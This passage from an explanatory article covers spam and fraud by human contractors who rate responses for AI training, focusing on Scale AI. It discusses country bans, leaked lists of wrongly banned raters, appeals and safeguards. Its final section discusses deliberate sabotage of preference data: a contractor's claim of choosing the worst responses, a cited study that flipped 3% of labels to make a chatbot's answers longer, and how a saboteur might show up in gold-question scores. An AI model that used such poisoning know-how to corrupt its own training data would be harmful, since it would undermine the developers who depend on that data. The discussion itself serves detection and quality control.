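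Scale relied on reviewers to find spam, but the former manager said there were too few of them. The manager recalled another team once sending "800 spammers" into their group, who then spammed every task, though that number does not come from the documents. Scale also advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a detector for AI-written text. OpenAI's internal rules forbid reviewers from using such detectors.

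Many spammers still got paid, according to former contractors, and some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Various memos called for rejecting or removing contractors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. The journalist Jon Gold relays a report by the news site Rest of World that Scale's subsidiary Remotasks cut off workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, though spam may not have been the reason.

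Banning a country is an inaccurate way to remove spammers. Even if spammers held 30% of a country's accounts, 70% of the banned accounts would belong to honest workers. Country bans are also easy to get around. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work, in which someone with a US or European account hires a worker elsewhere and the two split the pay. A country ban probably pushes some honest workers into this market, which makes rater scores less useful because the person who earned an account's good record may no longer be the one using it.

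Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly true, since Scale could have received a great deal of spam and removed most of it. The published details don't show how much reached Google.

Scale now has more ways to check who is working. It says it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud, and that contributors on certain projects agree to a separate tool that records their time and screen activity. The privacy group noyb has complained to regulators in four European countries that Scale's Outlier platform illegally monitors more than 900,000 freelancers, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Scale calls the complaints unfounded.

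This kind of monitoring intrudes on workers' privacy, but it gives evidence that labels can't provide. A screen recording might reveal a chatbot window or a second person using the account. It could also clear an honest rater with unusual preferences by showing that they had spent several minutes reading both responses.

### Nearly 1,000 mistaken bans

Business Insider reported in 2025 that Scale had kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that there were 85 documents, with thousands of pages. Some spreadsheets marked contractors as high quality, low quality or cheating, and one list named nearly 1,000 people who had been "mistakenly banned". Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of its documents.

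The list proves that wrongful bans happened, but it gives no error rate, because the total number of bans is unknown.

| If Scale had banned | Known mistakes as a share of bans |
|---|---|
| 2,000 people | about 50% |
| 10,000 people | about 10% |
| 100,000 people | about 1% |

Even with the total, this share would be a minimum, because the list includes only mistakes that Scale had noticed, and a banned rater who never complained may not have got a second look. The list also doesn't show what caused the mistakes. A faulty identity check, a software error and a reviewer's bad judgment would each need a different remedy.

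Some of the exposed files were also editable. If those included the rater lists, anyone with the link could have labelled an honest rater a cheat or removed that label from an actual cheat.

### What a wrong ban costs and how a rater can contest it

A banned contractor loses the income at once. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported pay of more than $50 an hour on some assignments. At $50 an hour, a person working 20 hours a week would lose $1,000 a week. Finding new work can also take unpaid time. Outlier workers in Down (2026), *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, describe repeated unpaid interviews with an AI system to qualify for projects.

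Contractors also need to know what they are accused of to contest it. One person who admitted to Cox that they had used AI shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This person knew what they had done, but someone who hadn't used AI would have little to reply to if their letter gave no more detail than that.

Other workers describe similar problems. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) reports complaints of opaque dismissals. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among US data workers' problems. These are workers' own accounts and don't establish how many dismissals were wrong.

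There is even less evidence about formal appeals. Fairwork, a University of Oxford project that rates gig-work platforms, gave Scale's Remotasks one point out of ten in 2023, according to the newsletter The Tynan Files. Remotasks got no points for fair management, a category that covers whether workers can learn the reasons for a decision and appeal against it. Scale may have changed its procedures since then. Neither Scale nor anyone else in the industry seems to have published figures on how many banned raters appeal or how many win.

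### Safeguards against wrongful bans

A company can keep suspicious labels out of training immediately and take longer to decide whether to ban the rater. OpenAI's experiment with five groups of raters suggests that leaving out some labels does little harm, at least when they come from raters with ordinary tastes.

Human review is the safeguard that companies most clearly use already, but its accuracy is unknown. One contractor told Cox that colleagues often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether AI wrote them, and that the answer is usually yes. Those answers may be mostly right, or the reviewers may suspect AI too readily. A company could find out with the equivalent of gold questions, by giving reviewers some work that it knows people wrote without AI and counting how often they call it AI.

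The best experimental evidence for giving raters notice comes from Hata and colleagues' test of cutoffs. Image labellers who could see their own scores often recovered when the cutoff was lenient. Their tasks had right answers, so the result may not carry over fully to preferences, and notice can also help cheats adapt. A reasonable compromise would be to tell raters which pieces of work are in question and let them explain, without revealing everything that raised suspicion.

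A second test also helps, as long as it uses different evidence. If one reviewer suspects a rater because of their prose style, the second reviewer shouldn't also look only at prose style.

Giving a rater's labels less weight is a milder response to low-quality work than a ban, and it lets the company keep learning about the rater. A new rater who scores badly on 20 labels may do well on the next 200, which the company would never see if it banned them after the first 20. RGPO's results are only weak evidence that reducing the weight of these labels also improves the trained model.

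Lowering a rater's weight makes less sense for fraud. If a rater pasted in a chatbot's choices, the labels don't record that person's judgment, so a company has good reason to discard them. The spreadsheets Business Insider found at least separated "low quality" from "cheating", which is useful if the company treats the two groups differently.

### Has anyone deliberately sabotaged a model?

Nearly all the bad work in these accounts looks like an attempt to get paid for less effort. The exception is an anonymous contractor who has trained models for various AI companies and told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst responses to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. The claim is unverified, and there is no evidence of any effect on a model. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a company confirming that a paid rater deliberately corrupted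 its preference data.

IBTimes Australia quotes the contractor as doubting that it makes much difference, because hundreds of other people rate the same kind of results. That doubt is reasonable, since if 300 people contributed equally, each would supply 0.3% of the labels. Wang and colleagues needed to flip at least 3% to make a chatbot's answers longer, and they chose which labels to flip. This contractor describes no goal beyond making the models worse.

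The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because a company could easily ban a saboteur without recognising the sabotage. Someone who picks the worse response on half of all clear comparisons and clicks at random on the rest will be right 25% of the time, which is low enough to look deliberate. Someone who picks the worse response on only one in ten and clicks at random on the rest will be right 45% of the time. On 50 gold questions, that person would average 22.5 correct answers and someone who always clicks at random would average 25, so the company would probably ban both as spammers.
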